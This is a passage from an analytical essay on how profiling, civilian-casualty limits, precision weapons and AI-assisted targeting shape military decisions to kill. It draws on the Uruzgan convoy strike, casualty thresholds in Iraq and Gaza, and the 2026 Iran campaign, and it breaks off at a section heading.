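The CIA began using signature strikes widely in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, under George W. Bush. Barack Obama continued them there and allowed a version in Yemen in 2012. That year American officials told the New York Times about a State Department joke that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp. The practice has spread beyond counterterrorism. In 2025 the American military began sinking boats it said were carrying drugs, and Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing that officials did not think they had to identify the people aboard before attacking.

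Officials have seldom defended signature strikes in detail, but Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA when it expanded them, did so in 2016. He wrote that they rested on a long history of intelligence from several sources and had often killed senior al-Qaeda leaders. There is also a good legal argument for them, since the law of war has never required soldiers to know their enemies' names. In 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined the reported signatures and judged some adequate, such as transporting weapons for al-Qaeda, and others inadequate, such as keeping company with known militants. On this view, a signature's legality depends on whether the behavior it describes would itself make someone a lawful target.

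Bandura called the practice "death by profiling" and objected that profiles wrongly match too many people, which the SKYNET arithmetic also supports. He quoted a former drone operator who said, "We're not going after people – we are going after their cell phones." Long surveillance can also miss civilians. In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the aid workers Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said afterwards that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign that civilians were there.

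### Four hours over Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder 2021) describes the attack as the only operation involving an armed drone that outsiders can follow in such detail, because the military released transcripts of the crew's conversation. The military justified the strike as self-defense, not as a signature strike, but the people behind it knew none of the passengers' names and judged them by their behavior. The transcripts therefore show how watchers match people to a profile.

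An American special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. When a gunship reported vehicles a few miles away, the controller who directed aircraft from the ground answered, "those vehicles are bad". Only their presence in the area connected the vehicles to the radio calls.

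The controller then needed evidence of hostile intent. A drone crew in Nevada took over surveillance, and image analysts in Florida examined the same video. Holder says the strike required weapons, men of fighting age and movements that looked like an attack. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory published by Geographical Imaginations, follows the search minute by minute. The table compares what the watchers saw with how the crew interpreted it.

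| What the watchers saw | The crew's reading | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| cold spots on the passengers' chests, but no clear weapons | the men were hiding weapons under their clothes | they had no weapons |
| a scuffle in the back of a truck | possible use of human shields | unclear; analysts had just seen a man help a child into a vehicle |
| passengers stopping to pray at dawn | "that's what they do" | devout Muslims pray at dawn |
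| vehicles traveling together in the dark | a convoy | families seeking safety in numbers from the Taliban |
| vehicles turning west, away from Khod | a flanking maneuver | they were traveling to Kandahar |

Almost anything the passengers did was taken as confirmation of the profile. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he replied, "travelled north".

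The analysts in Florida noticed evidence against the profile. When they reported a child, the drone's pilot complained that they were quick to identify children but not rifles, and he passed the report on as a "possible" child. Later the lead analyst wrote that the vehicles were too far from the Americans to be flanking them. The crew answered that passing jets had frightened the vehicles off their course, and did not pass her view to the controller, whom she could not contact herself. At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males" and two possible children. The controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes, although nothing in the picture had changed, the children were being described as adolescents, and the controller had remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

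The helicopters fired at 8:46, when the vehicles were 21 kilometers from Khod. Their crews had no access to the drone's video. Within six minutes someone saw women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone saw children. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. The American military counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders named 23.

The military investigation found that the crew had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and the NATO commander punished six officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). But Holder notes that the investigation found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

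The crew had some reason to be suspicious. The Afghan soldiers had told the Americans that nobody drove down that road at night with lights on except to reinforce the Taliban. The pilot told investigators that assuming an attack was the "conservative" choice, because it protected the soldiers on the ground. Holder does not think the crew knew the passengers were civilians. He argues that because they were looking for grounds to strike, they had no reason to ask whether the passengers were civilians, and that nobody in the transcript suggests the passengers might not be Taliban. He concedes that one case can't show how common this is.

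### Is it worse to die as a profile?

Some philosophers and lawyers object to killing of this kind even when it hits the right people. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that taking a life is justified only if a human has weighed the reasons for it, so nobody may delegate the decision to an automated process. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations' expert on extrajudicial killings, made the related argument that a machine's target becomes zeros and ones and has nobody to ask for mercy. Bandura quotes his warning that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter."

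Both men were writing about autonomous weapons, but their argument seems to apply to signature strikes too, since the victim is killed for resembling a type. Artillery is the obvious problem for this argument, because gunners who shell a trench do not consider any of the men in it as individuals, and most people who accept war accept that. The gunners also rely on a profile, in their case the enemy's uniform.

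A defender of the dignity argument can reply that soldiers know what their uniform means and can surrender. The Hazara families did not know that praying at dawn and driving in a group would count against them, and they had no way to tell the people watching who they were. I find this reply persuasive, but only as an objection to secret and careless profiles, whoever applies them.

The dignity argument is also harder to defend if using a program would save lives. Suppose officers working unaided would kill ten civilians in a campaign, and officers following a program would kill five. It would be hard to explain to the families of the five additional victims that their relatives had to die so that somebody could consider them properly. The argument might still justify some extra deaths, but its defenders would need to say how many.

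Uruzgan also shows that human deliberation is too weak a condition if it only means that people thought about the strike. Dozens of people watched and discussed the vehicles for about four hours. Asaro could answer that they never deliberated about the question that mattered, whether the passengers were fighters. But then his condition depends on how well people think, and a person who approves a program's recommendation might or might not meet it.

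The argument also doesn't show whether data makes people more willing to kill. People might kill a man without considering him as an individual, but they might have been just as willing to kill him after reading his life story.

### Seeing a person and killing him anyway

Drone crews see far more of their victims than bomber crews did. Bandura wrote that pilots were not distraught about killing combatants when they felt the killing was justified, but that close-up video of dead women and children haunted them. British crews have given similar accounts of watching their targets. So a camera can make people seem more human to those watching them, which a score is unlikely to do.

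But people also kill those whose humanity they fully recognize. In their five experiments, Valdesolo and colleagues defined dehumanization as failing to see that someone can think, feel and make plans. In one, they asked 101 Americans how much they approved of drone strikes. Some rated strikes that killed innocent Iraqi civilians as collateral damage, and those who saw less mental life in the civilians approved more. Others rated strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists, and their approval had no significant relation to how human they thought the terrorists were.

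That experiment showed only a correlation, so the researchers ran another in which they varied the description of the victim. They asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man. Others read that he was called John and was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. On a scale of 1 to 7, willingness to hurt him for money averaged 4.64 for the bare description and 3.90 for John. Willingness to punish him was almost the same for both, at 4.04 and 4.13. The researchers argue that people who want to punish someone want him to understand and suffer, so they need him to have a mind.

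The difference between the two motives was only marginally significant in that experiment, and the participants were paid volunteers imagining a broken thumb. But in 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated the study by Valdesolo and colleagues. Critics have also called the study's definition of dehumanization too narrow, because people who compare others to vermin may recognize that they have minds and still despise them. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, called the narrow definition a strength. The definition raises a problem for Bandura's 1975 shock experiment, though. The remark participants overheard likened people to animals but also insulted them, so the insult alone may have made the participants harsher.

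The Uruzgan crew fits these findings well. They used impersonal terms, and one of them said that a truck "would make a beautiful target". But they also thought the passengers were cunning enough to hide rifles, plan a flanking move and use human shields. The pilot was not indifferent to the passengers, because he hoped they would drown as their vehicles struggled across a river. Telling the crew that the passengers were families would have helped the passengers more than reminding the crew that these people had feelings and plans.

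If the experiments carry over to war, seeing people as data has less effect on an officer's willingness to kill his target than on his willingness to kill the people nearby. The officer has a reason to think that a militant deserves to die, but no such reason for the militant's children or the family downstairs. Indifference may also make officers more willing to approve strikes on junior militants when they do so mainly to meet a demand for targets, since that is closer to killing for gain than to punishment.

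### What is lost when nobody watches

An officer who only listens for a man's voice, as some Israeli officers did, will not see a child climb into a vehicle or notice that the vehicles are driving away. People who watched for hours over Uruzgan noticed both, and the commander might well have held fire if the crew had passed on these observations unrevised. The observations were also recorded, so investigators could learn who had noticed what. Replacing the watching with a score therefore removes some chances to discover a mistake, and the chance for a watcher to start seeing a target as a person.

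Human observation can fail too. In Uruzgan it failed because the crew had made up their minds, and the analysts' doubts had to go through them to reach the people who could stop the strike. Software might have done better in some ways. A program that recognized a child would not have softened its report because a pilot was annoyed, and it could have sent the report straight to the ground commander. But the commander might still have ignored it, as the cadets at the simulated checkpoint largely ignored their labels. A program trained on earlier crews' judgments could also have learned to classify every 13-year-old as a man of fighting age.

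Much depends on how the staff use the time that software saves them. They could let a program pick out the farmhouse and then spend longer watching it for signs that the people inside are civilians. The Israeli officers described moving on to the next name instead.

Recommendations made from data probably strengthen the mechanistic form of dehumanization, in which people see victims as interchangeable and feel little about them. There is no good evidence that they strengthen contempt, which the Uruzgan crew felt without such recommendations. The effect is probably greatest for bystanders and low-ranking suspects. This judgment is tentative because the experiments used online volunteers, and none compared people who see a man's score with people who have watched him for a day.

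## What happens to judgment when acceptable civilian deaths become a number?

Targeting staff describe a suspect by his calls and movements, but they usually record his neighbors only as the number of civilian deaths they expect from the strike. Armed forces have also set limits on that number, called civilian-casualty thresholds or non-combatant casualty values. A relatively junior commander may approve a strike up to the limit but must ask a superior to exceed it. The limit makes an army think about civilians before it bombs, but it also lets an officer approve their deaths because someone senior has already approved the number.

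### How staff arrive at the number

In the American method of collateral damage estimation, which NATO has approved for its own operations, analysts estimate civilian casualties only after trying to avoid them. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who served in military operations, explains that analysts first work out how far the weapon's blast and fragments can cause harm. If a home or school lies within that radius, they try to remove the danger by delaying the fuse so that the target's own walls contain the blast, changing the direction of attack, or aiming at a different part of the building. If civilians are still at risk, the analysts estimate how many the strike may kill or injure.

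Suppose the first bomb for the furniture workshop would affect 1,000 square meters of the flats next door. A population table gives three people per 100 square meters at night, so the analyst assumes 30 people are there. If the casualty factor for that bomb is 0.2, she expects six deaths. The smaller bomb would affect a third of the floor space and ten people, so she expects two deaths. These figures are invented, but analysts combine the real ones in much the same way.

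Analysts must replace the table's figure when they have better intelligence, for example if surveillance shows that a building fills up during the day. Otherwise their estimate depends on the quality of the table. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that he and his colleagues used historical census figures, and that he was sure the data were very old.

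An average can also hide how many people a strike might kill. If a family of 12 is at home one night in four and a bomb would destroy the house, the expected number of deaths is three, but the strike will kill either 12 people or nobody. A commander with a limit of five expected civilian deaths could approve it without asking anyone.

Commanders use the estimate of civilian deaths to judge whether the deaths would be excessive and to determine who may approve the strike. In Just Security's example, a strike estimated to kill two civilians is proportionate, but the rules of engagement still require approval from a one-star general instead of the lower-ranking targeting team. The French armed forces' doctrine center, CICDE (2014), calls the estimate "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework."

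### Thirty, zero and twenty

The American limits on civilian deaths grew out of a dispute between a general and a lawyer. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a CIA drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that the general in charge wanted to fire, but a lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was certain they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never killed him.

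Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on limits for civilian deaths. According to Gersten, the numbers were meant mainly for use against lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit was six and only four people stood near the target, the general could fire and the lawyers "could be told to stand down". This account rests on Gersten's memory about twenty years later, when he still thought the lawyer had been wrong. If he is right, the limits began as a way to end legal objections.

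American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with a limit of 30 expected civilian deaths per strike. For Afghanistan, the best-documented restriction is a directive that General Stanley McChrystal issued in 2009. It allowed air strikes on residential compounds only "under very limited and prescribed conditions", according to Just Security. The military classified those conditions, so the public can't tell whether they included a number.

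In the war on ISIS, the limit on acceptable civilian deaths was zero for most targets until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Gersten said that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. A limit of zero did not prevent all civilian deaths. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes an official report that found a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had exceeded its limit, written as "NCV = 0".

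The Pentagon removed the limits from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found them "effective or useful". The change may have been smaller than it sounds because, according to Just Security, the rank of the officer who can approve a strike still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules of engagement allow.

Israel sharply raised its limits on civilian deaths after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine that the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked, and several times authorized killing more than 100 to reach a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported similar limits after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets. According to Reuters' *Israeli military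 loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper found that the military had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the high command had on a few occasions approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100.

In earlier wars the limit had usually been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. The military also removed its daily cap on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger, which Common Dreams put at 500. In November 2023 it halved the limit for low-level targets, but the rules remained far looser than before the war.

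JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* (2024) says the Times confirmed and deepened reporting by +972. The two outlets may have shared some sources, but the six officers Abraham interviewed for +972 can account for only a few of the Times' interviews. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which also suggests that officers used this authority.

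The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed. It told the Times that its methods had always complied with the law, that the war was "unprecedented and hardly comparable to other theaters of hostilities worldwide", and that these conditions affected its choice of targets and the precautions it could take. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. Such a threat could justify accepting more civilian deaths to stop an attack or kill an important commander. It is harder to see why it justified killing 20 people to kill one low-ranking fighter at home, when the military had previously accepted no civilian deaths in such a strike.

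American policy has also loosened, although the Pentagon has published no new number. Drawing on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened its categories of targets. Lowering the authorization level has much the same effect as raising a threshold for civilian deaths, because if a colonel may now approve a strike that once needed a general, he can accept more deaths without asking anyone.

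Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has weakened other checks too. In early 2025 he asked senior commanders about cutting the program for protecting civilians, and all of them opposed ending it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). He kept only a handful of its staff, although the Pentagon may now revive part of it. Human Rights Watch says he also replaced the senior military lawyers of the army, navy and air force. In remarks about the war with Iran that Democracy Now! broadcast, he said American forces had "maximum authorities granted personally by the president and yours truly".

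The Pentagon's count of civilians killed by American forces rose from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025, all of them in Yemen, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Most of the 153 died in two strikes, so the increase is weak evidence about how the new rules affect ordinary decisions.

### Why a limit is not a proportionality judgment

To judge proportionality, a commander compares the civilian harm he expects from an attack with its military advantage. He can apply a threshold by estimating only the harm. Suppose an army lets targeting officers approve any strike on a suspected fighter if they expect it to kill no more than 15 civilians. Over 1,000 strikes, the army has permitted up to 15,000 civilian deaths without requiring anyone to weigh what any one strike would achieve. The actual total would probably be lower, since many estimates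 would fall below 15, but the limit doesn't require that.

The limit can also send the wrong cases to a general. Suppose a storeroom guard is at home in a building with 14 civilians, and the officer who directs the enemy's rockets is in a building with 16. A targeting officer could approve the strike on the guard at once but would need a general's permission to strike the rocket commander, even though the strike on the guard is surely more likely to be disproportionate.

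A high limit can weaken the rule of precaution too. If the limit is 15, the strike on the workshop falls below it with either bomb, so no superior has to see the file and ask why the staff chose the larger one. Six deaths may also seem few to the officer beside a limit of 15, though they would seem many beside a limit of zero. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and here it is also a form of advantageous comparison.

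Defenders of thresholds can reply that commanders weigh the military advantage when they set the limit. The Americans would have accepted 30 deaths for bin Laden and none for a low-level commander because someone had judged how much each mattered. An army that carries out thousands of strikes can reasonably make some judgments in advance. But the legal test is the concrete and direct advantage of a particular attack, and a man's rank is a poor guide to that, since one low-ranking fighter may be about to launch a rocket while another has stopped fighting.

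The law also sets no cap on total civilian deaths. A commander who carefully weighed each of 1,000 strikes could lawfully cause thousands of them. The fault in the example is that the officers could approve every strike without weighing it.

### Blaming the limit

An officer who approves a strike with 14 expected civilian deaths under a limit of 15 can tell himself that his superiors have already accepted those deaths. Bandura's bank clerk used head office's rule in the same way when he refused the family a loan. The general who set the limit can say that he only decided who could approve strikes, and that the officer still had to judge each one. Both may be right about their own part, but neither has decided that killing this fighter justifies killing these 14 people.

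An officer who bombs a house under a limit on civilian deaths has a weaker excuse than one who was ordered to bomb it. His superior didn't choose the house and may never hear of it, and the officer could have refused the strike without disobeying anyone. But the limit also means he doesn't have to find a superior who will take responsibility, because it covers every house where the expected civilian deaths are below the limit.

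Critics of the military usually worry that numerical limits on civilian deaths let commanders avoid legal judgment. Gersten disliked the limits because he thought lawyers were trying to "quantify the morality" of decisions that commanders had trained all their lives to make and had to live with, rather than trusting commanders to make them. Both objections assume that people will rely on the number instead of considering the case.

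This testimony shows that an army gave its officers an excuse for approving strikes below the limit, much as the sweeping legal approval that one of Abraham's officers described would have. None of it measures how responsible the officers felt when they approved those strikes.

### When a limit restrains commanders

Military lawyers can argue that the limits add a safeguard to the law. Every strike must be proportionate, whatever the estimated civilian deaths, and a strike above the limit also needs approval from a more senior officer, who has more experience and may have more time. Some critics of American bombing agree that this helps. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a number, or something like it, "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian deaths. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, argued that commanders far from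 the people they bomb need such checks, and said there was "strong evidence" that lower limits mean less civilian harm.

David Deptula, a retired air force general, thought the limits restrained commanders too much. In his view, a limit of zero went far beyond what international law requires and prolonged the war on ISIS, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. He is right that the law permits some expected civilian deaths, but a limit of zero only required officers to ask permission before strikes expected to cause them.

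Approval may have been easy to get. Gersten, who helped run the campaign against ISIS, said he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15 civilian deaths, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Asking a superior who never refuses is a weak check. But Gersten was describing only the requests he made, and an officer who has to wake a general may drop a weak case or find a smaller bomb before calling.

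The defense is therefore strongest when the limit is close to zero, because any strike that staff expect to kill civilians then has to go to someone who can refuse it. It is much weaker at a limit of 20, because most strikes on a family house would fall below that number. Mid-ranking officers in Gaza could therefore avoid the review that the same procedure triggered in Iraq and Syria. A limit also can't restrain the people who are able to raise it, and Israel's leaders raised theirs immediately after the massacre, when fear and the desire for revenge were strongest.

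Even a low limit gives staff who want to avoid a call to headquarters a reason to estimate that nobody is at home, much as American officers in Vietnam had a reason to inflate the body count. Limits work better if the people who estimate civilian deaths are not also responsible for the number of strikes.

### Estimating who is at home

A limit on civilian deaths cannot protect people the staff do not know about. On 17 March 2017, American forces bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers threatening Iraqi troops nearby. The bomb killed the snipers, but it also set off explosives ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. According to Defense Daily, planners made no separate estimate just before the strike because the snipers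 were an immediate threat. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

American analysts use software to estimate civilian casualties, but Central Command says that trained analysts must enter the data and that the method is not an algorithm. The program analysts used against ISIS is now part of a more automated tool. The Pentagon has said that measuring how much such a tool reduces civilian casualties is generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who has studied the subject for the Joint Staff, strongly disagrees, partly because the military has never calibrated its estimates against the results of real strikes.

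The Times reported that the Israeli military in Gaza often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on estimates of cellphone usage, instead of watching a building extensively. Abraham's sources described software that took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had left.

That method can be badly wrong even when the phone data are right. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 houses with ten people in each, and the data correctly show that half the people have gone. The program assumes five people per house. But families tend to leave together, so 50 houses are empty and 50 still hold ten people. Because the army wants to bomb the suspect while he is at home, it will choose an occupied house. The officer expects the strike to kill four people besides the suspect, but it kills nine. Under a limit of five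 civilian deaths, he could approve it without asking anyone.

The undercount would be larger if the house had taken in relatives from elsewhere, and the estimate would be too high if the fighter had sent his family to safety. Watching the house could reveal either. Phone data can also help if staff use them to learn more about a place, and not as a reason to avoid looking at it. Garlasco, who had relied on old census figures in 2003, later worked with a university on using aggregated phone data to show the Pentagon when people were in an area it meant to attack.

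Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. This leaves fewer people to check the AI's results.

Officers could displace responsibility onto a casualty limit even before machines recommended targets, and people chose the high limits in Gaza. Machine recommendations probably strengthen that displacement. When one program supplies thousands of names and another estimates who is at home, officers can apply the limit to each house without anyone looking at the people inside. The evidence for this is testimony and reporting, mostly about one war. No experiment has compared officers who have a limit with officers who must justify every expected death.

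## Does the promise of precision lead to more strikes?

A more precise weapon lets more strikes pass under the same casualty limit. Suppose a commander may approve strikes expected to kill up to 15 civilians. Bombing a rocket store beside a market would kill an estimated 28, so he has to ask a general. With a guided bomb that endangers half as many bystanders, the estimate falls to 14 and he can approve the strike himself. He can also say truthfully that the new bomb is better than the old one. This advantageous comparison can serve as a moral justification too, since a war that spares civilians seems a better war to fight.

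### What "precision" can mean

People call bombing precise when the weapon hits the point its crew aimed at, when the staff chose the right thing to aim at, or when a campaign kills few civilians. Engineers measure only the accuracy of the weapon. Their usual figure is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the weapons should land. If it is five meters for the type of bomb meant for the furniture workshop, half of them should land within five meters of the chosen spot on the roof. The figure does not depend on whether the workshop really holds rocket parts or how many people are asleep in the flats next door.

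Guiding a weapon to a target is often easier than identifying the target. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that insurgents avoid uniforms and live among civilians, so an army has to identify them before accurate weapons are any use. A drone helps because it can watch a house for hours or days, but accuracy doesn't correct a false identification. As far as anyone has reported, the missiles that destroyed the school in Minab landed where American staff had aimed them.

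Two days after that strike, Pete Hegseth called the campaign the "most-precise aerial operation in history", according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. He may have been right about the weapons, but whether the campaign spared civilians also depended on which targets were chosen and how many there were.

### A duty to use the better weapon

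The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the best-known case for a duty to use drones in a 2010 article, "Moral Predators". He argued that a commander who orders someone to do a justified task must not expose that person to a deadly risk that doesn't help accomplish it. We would blame a police chief who sent an officer to defuse a bomb by hand when a robot could do it equally well. Likewise, if a drone can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed aircraft, a commander should use the drone. Strawser required that the drone be no worse at sparing civilians, and he thought drones were often better.

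Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, describes Strawser's arguments as conditional, applying only if the strike is justified in the first place. A listener who forgets that condition may think that drones justify strikes.

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, answered the complaint that drones make force "too easy" by arguing that nobody can judge this without some idea of how much force would be right. If a strike would prevent a massacre, making it easier is an improvement. Critics who want the harms of war to deter politicians from bad decisions also have to accept that soldiers and civilians will suffer those harms, as a kind of hostage. This is a strong reply, because it would be perverse to use a less precise bomb on the workshop so that the commander will hesitate before bombing the next one.

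By the same reasoning, armies might have a duty to use targeting software. If a program distinguished fighters from civilians better than analysts could, refusing to use it would get civilians killed. The argument depends on evidence that such programs are better at this, and armies have published very little of it.

A precise strike can also be easy to justify when it is compared with a less precise one rather than with no strike. In a 2013 speech, Barack Obama said that conventional air power and missiles were less precise than drones and likely to kill more civilians. That is a good reason to choose a drone over a bomber, but not to strike a man whom the United States would otherwise have left alone.

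### When each strike kills fewer people and the campaign kills more

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a month that kill an average of four civilians each, or 400 in all. It then buys better bombs and software, and the average falls to two. Because strikes now look more acceptable and targets are easier to find, it carries out 300 a month, and civilian deaths rise to 600. Commanders can say that their strikes kill half as many civilians on average as before, even though total civilian deaths have risen by half. The total rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the deaths per strike shrink, which in this example means whenever strikes more than double.

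The 600 deaths don't prove that the new policy is worse. Better weapons saved 200 people in the strikes the air force would have made anyway, and the 200 additional strikes killed 400. If those additional strikes destroyed rocket launchers that would have killed thousands, or replaced a ground assault on the town, the policy may be right. If they killed junior militants at home, it probably isn't. The average of two deaths per strike would be the same in either case, so officials who quote it will avoid the question of whether the additional strikes were justified.

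Two critics of precise warfare have each explained part of how this happens. Maja Zehfuss, who studies international politics, argued in 2011 that praise for accurate weapons makes bombing itself look ethical, although accuracy concerns only where the bomb lands. Neta Crawford, in *Accountability for Killing* (2013), described "systemic" collateral damage, deaths that no one intends but that follow predictably from an armed force's rules and procedures. In the example above, each commander might regard the deaths of two civilians in his strike as an accident, but the staff who planned 300 strikes could have predicted about 600 deaths.

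In *Humane* (2021), Samuel Moyn argued that as Americans made their wars less brutal, they lost interest in ending them. He drew on Tolstoy, whose Prince Andrei says in *War and Peace* that without the pretense of chivalry people would fight only when the cause was worth dying for. Moyn's history is suggestive, but the American public may instead have tolerated the long war on terrorism because few Americans were dying in it.

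Other scholars compare low-risk war with insurance. An insured driver has less reason to avoid a crash because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Walsh and Schulzke report that Sarah Kreps and John Kaag applied this idea to drones, since the country that uses them passes the risks of fighting to foreign civilians. Car safety is a closer parallel to the 300 strikes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drive safer cars less carefully, which can cancel some of the benefit.

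### What surveys of Americans found

The evidence on whether new weapons make people more willing to use force comes mainly from surveys about drones. In the polls from 2012 and 2013 that Walsh and Schulzke collected, between 53 and 83 percent of Americans supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists abroad. That range suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording. In a 2015 Pew poll, 58 percent were in favor, but 80 percent were concerned that strikes might endanger innocent civilians. According to OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians*, Kreps has noted that most polls hardly mention civilian casualties, which probably exaggerates support.

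Walsh and Schulzke therefore ran experiments. In one, a representative sample of 1,000 adults imagined being secretary of defense and chose between pairs of planned attacks. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target, the purpose, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the reactions of allies and international bodies. People preferred drones to ground troops, but not significantly to crewed aircraft. Replacing troops with drones also affected their choices less than a high risk of civilian deaths did. The researchers concluded that people liked drones mainly for keeping Americans safe, and less for their precision.

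Even that effect may be partly a reaction to perceived danger rather than to drones. Someone who reads that commanders chose a drone may guess that the place is too dangerous for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, reran the comparison three times, leading participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the attack was then no different for drones than for ground troops.

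Walsh and Schulzke led some participants to expect few civilian deaths and others to expect more, then gave everyone the same result. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret, more sympathy for the victims' families and less satisfaction with the attack, which is the opposite of the effect critics fear from the promise of precision. Walsh (2013) similarly argued in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* that people tolerate civilian deaths less when the weapons are precise. In one of his experiments, which he described in The American Prospect, 1,248 Americans recruited online read invented news stories about planned strikes. According to Just Security, his data suggest that civilian deaths may reduce support for drone strikes more than American military deaths do.

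A government that promises precision may therefore face a stronger backlash over its mistakes if the public hears about them. But it may also persuade people that the deaths were accidents. In six survey experiments for a dissertation described in Inkstick, Roblin found that support for force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. An official who calls a strike surgical encourages people to see civilian deaths as accidental, even when his staff had estimated the number beforehand.

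These studies are good evidence about what Americans will accept, but they surveyed the public, not the people who approve strikes. They therefore can't show whether precision makes targeting officers less careful. Participants judged one imaginary attack at a time, whereas the worry about precision concerns hundreds of decisions over months. The experiments also didn't compare targets recommended by software with targets found by people.

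Presidents' use of drones is a more direct test, though hard to interpret. Philosophy Talk's *The Ethics of Drone Warfare* says that there were nine times as many drone attacks under Obama as under George W. Bush, and that people justified the increase by the weapons' precision. But Bush had already sped up the strikes in 2008, and Obama wanted to bring American troops home, so some drone strikes may have replaced fighting on the ground. Leaders can also win support for a war without drones. Walsh and Schulzke point out that more than 70 percent of Americans consistently favored the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

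### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest test so far of whether software increases the number of strikes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These included Revolutionary Guard headquarters, ships, submarines, missile sites and air defenses, according to Defense One (2026).

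In a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools could cut work from hours or even days to seconds. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson for *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026) that the tools screened incoming data and generated "points of interest", leaving analysts more time for verification. He said the tools did not make targeting decisions.

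Anonymous sources described a larger role. They told the Washington Post that Maven, working with Claude, suggested hundreds of possible targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). The two accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest with coordinates and a rank is hard to distinguish from a proposed target. Even if the sources are right that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, people could still have found many of the first day's targets.

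Caine said the operation was the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. Ten teams that each prepared one target a day could have prepared 1,000 in 100 days. War on the Rocks divided 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and got about 86 seconds per decision, which would be alarming if one officer had approved all the targets in turn that day. The planning period left time to look again at the school in Minab, which makes the failure to do so harder to excuse.

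### What would have driven the pace without AI

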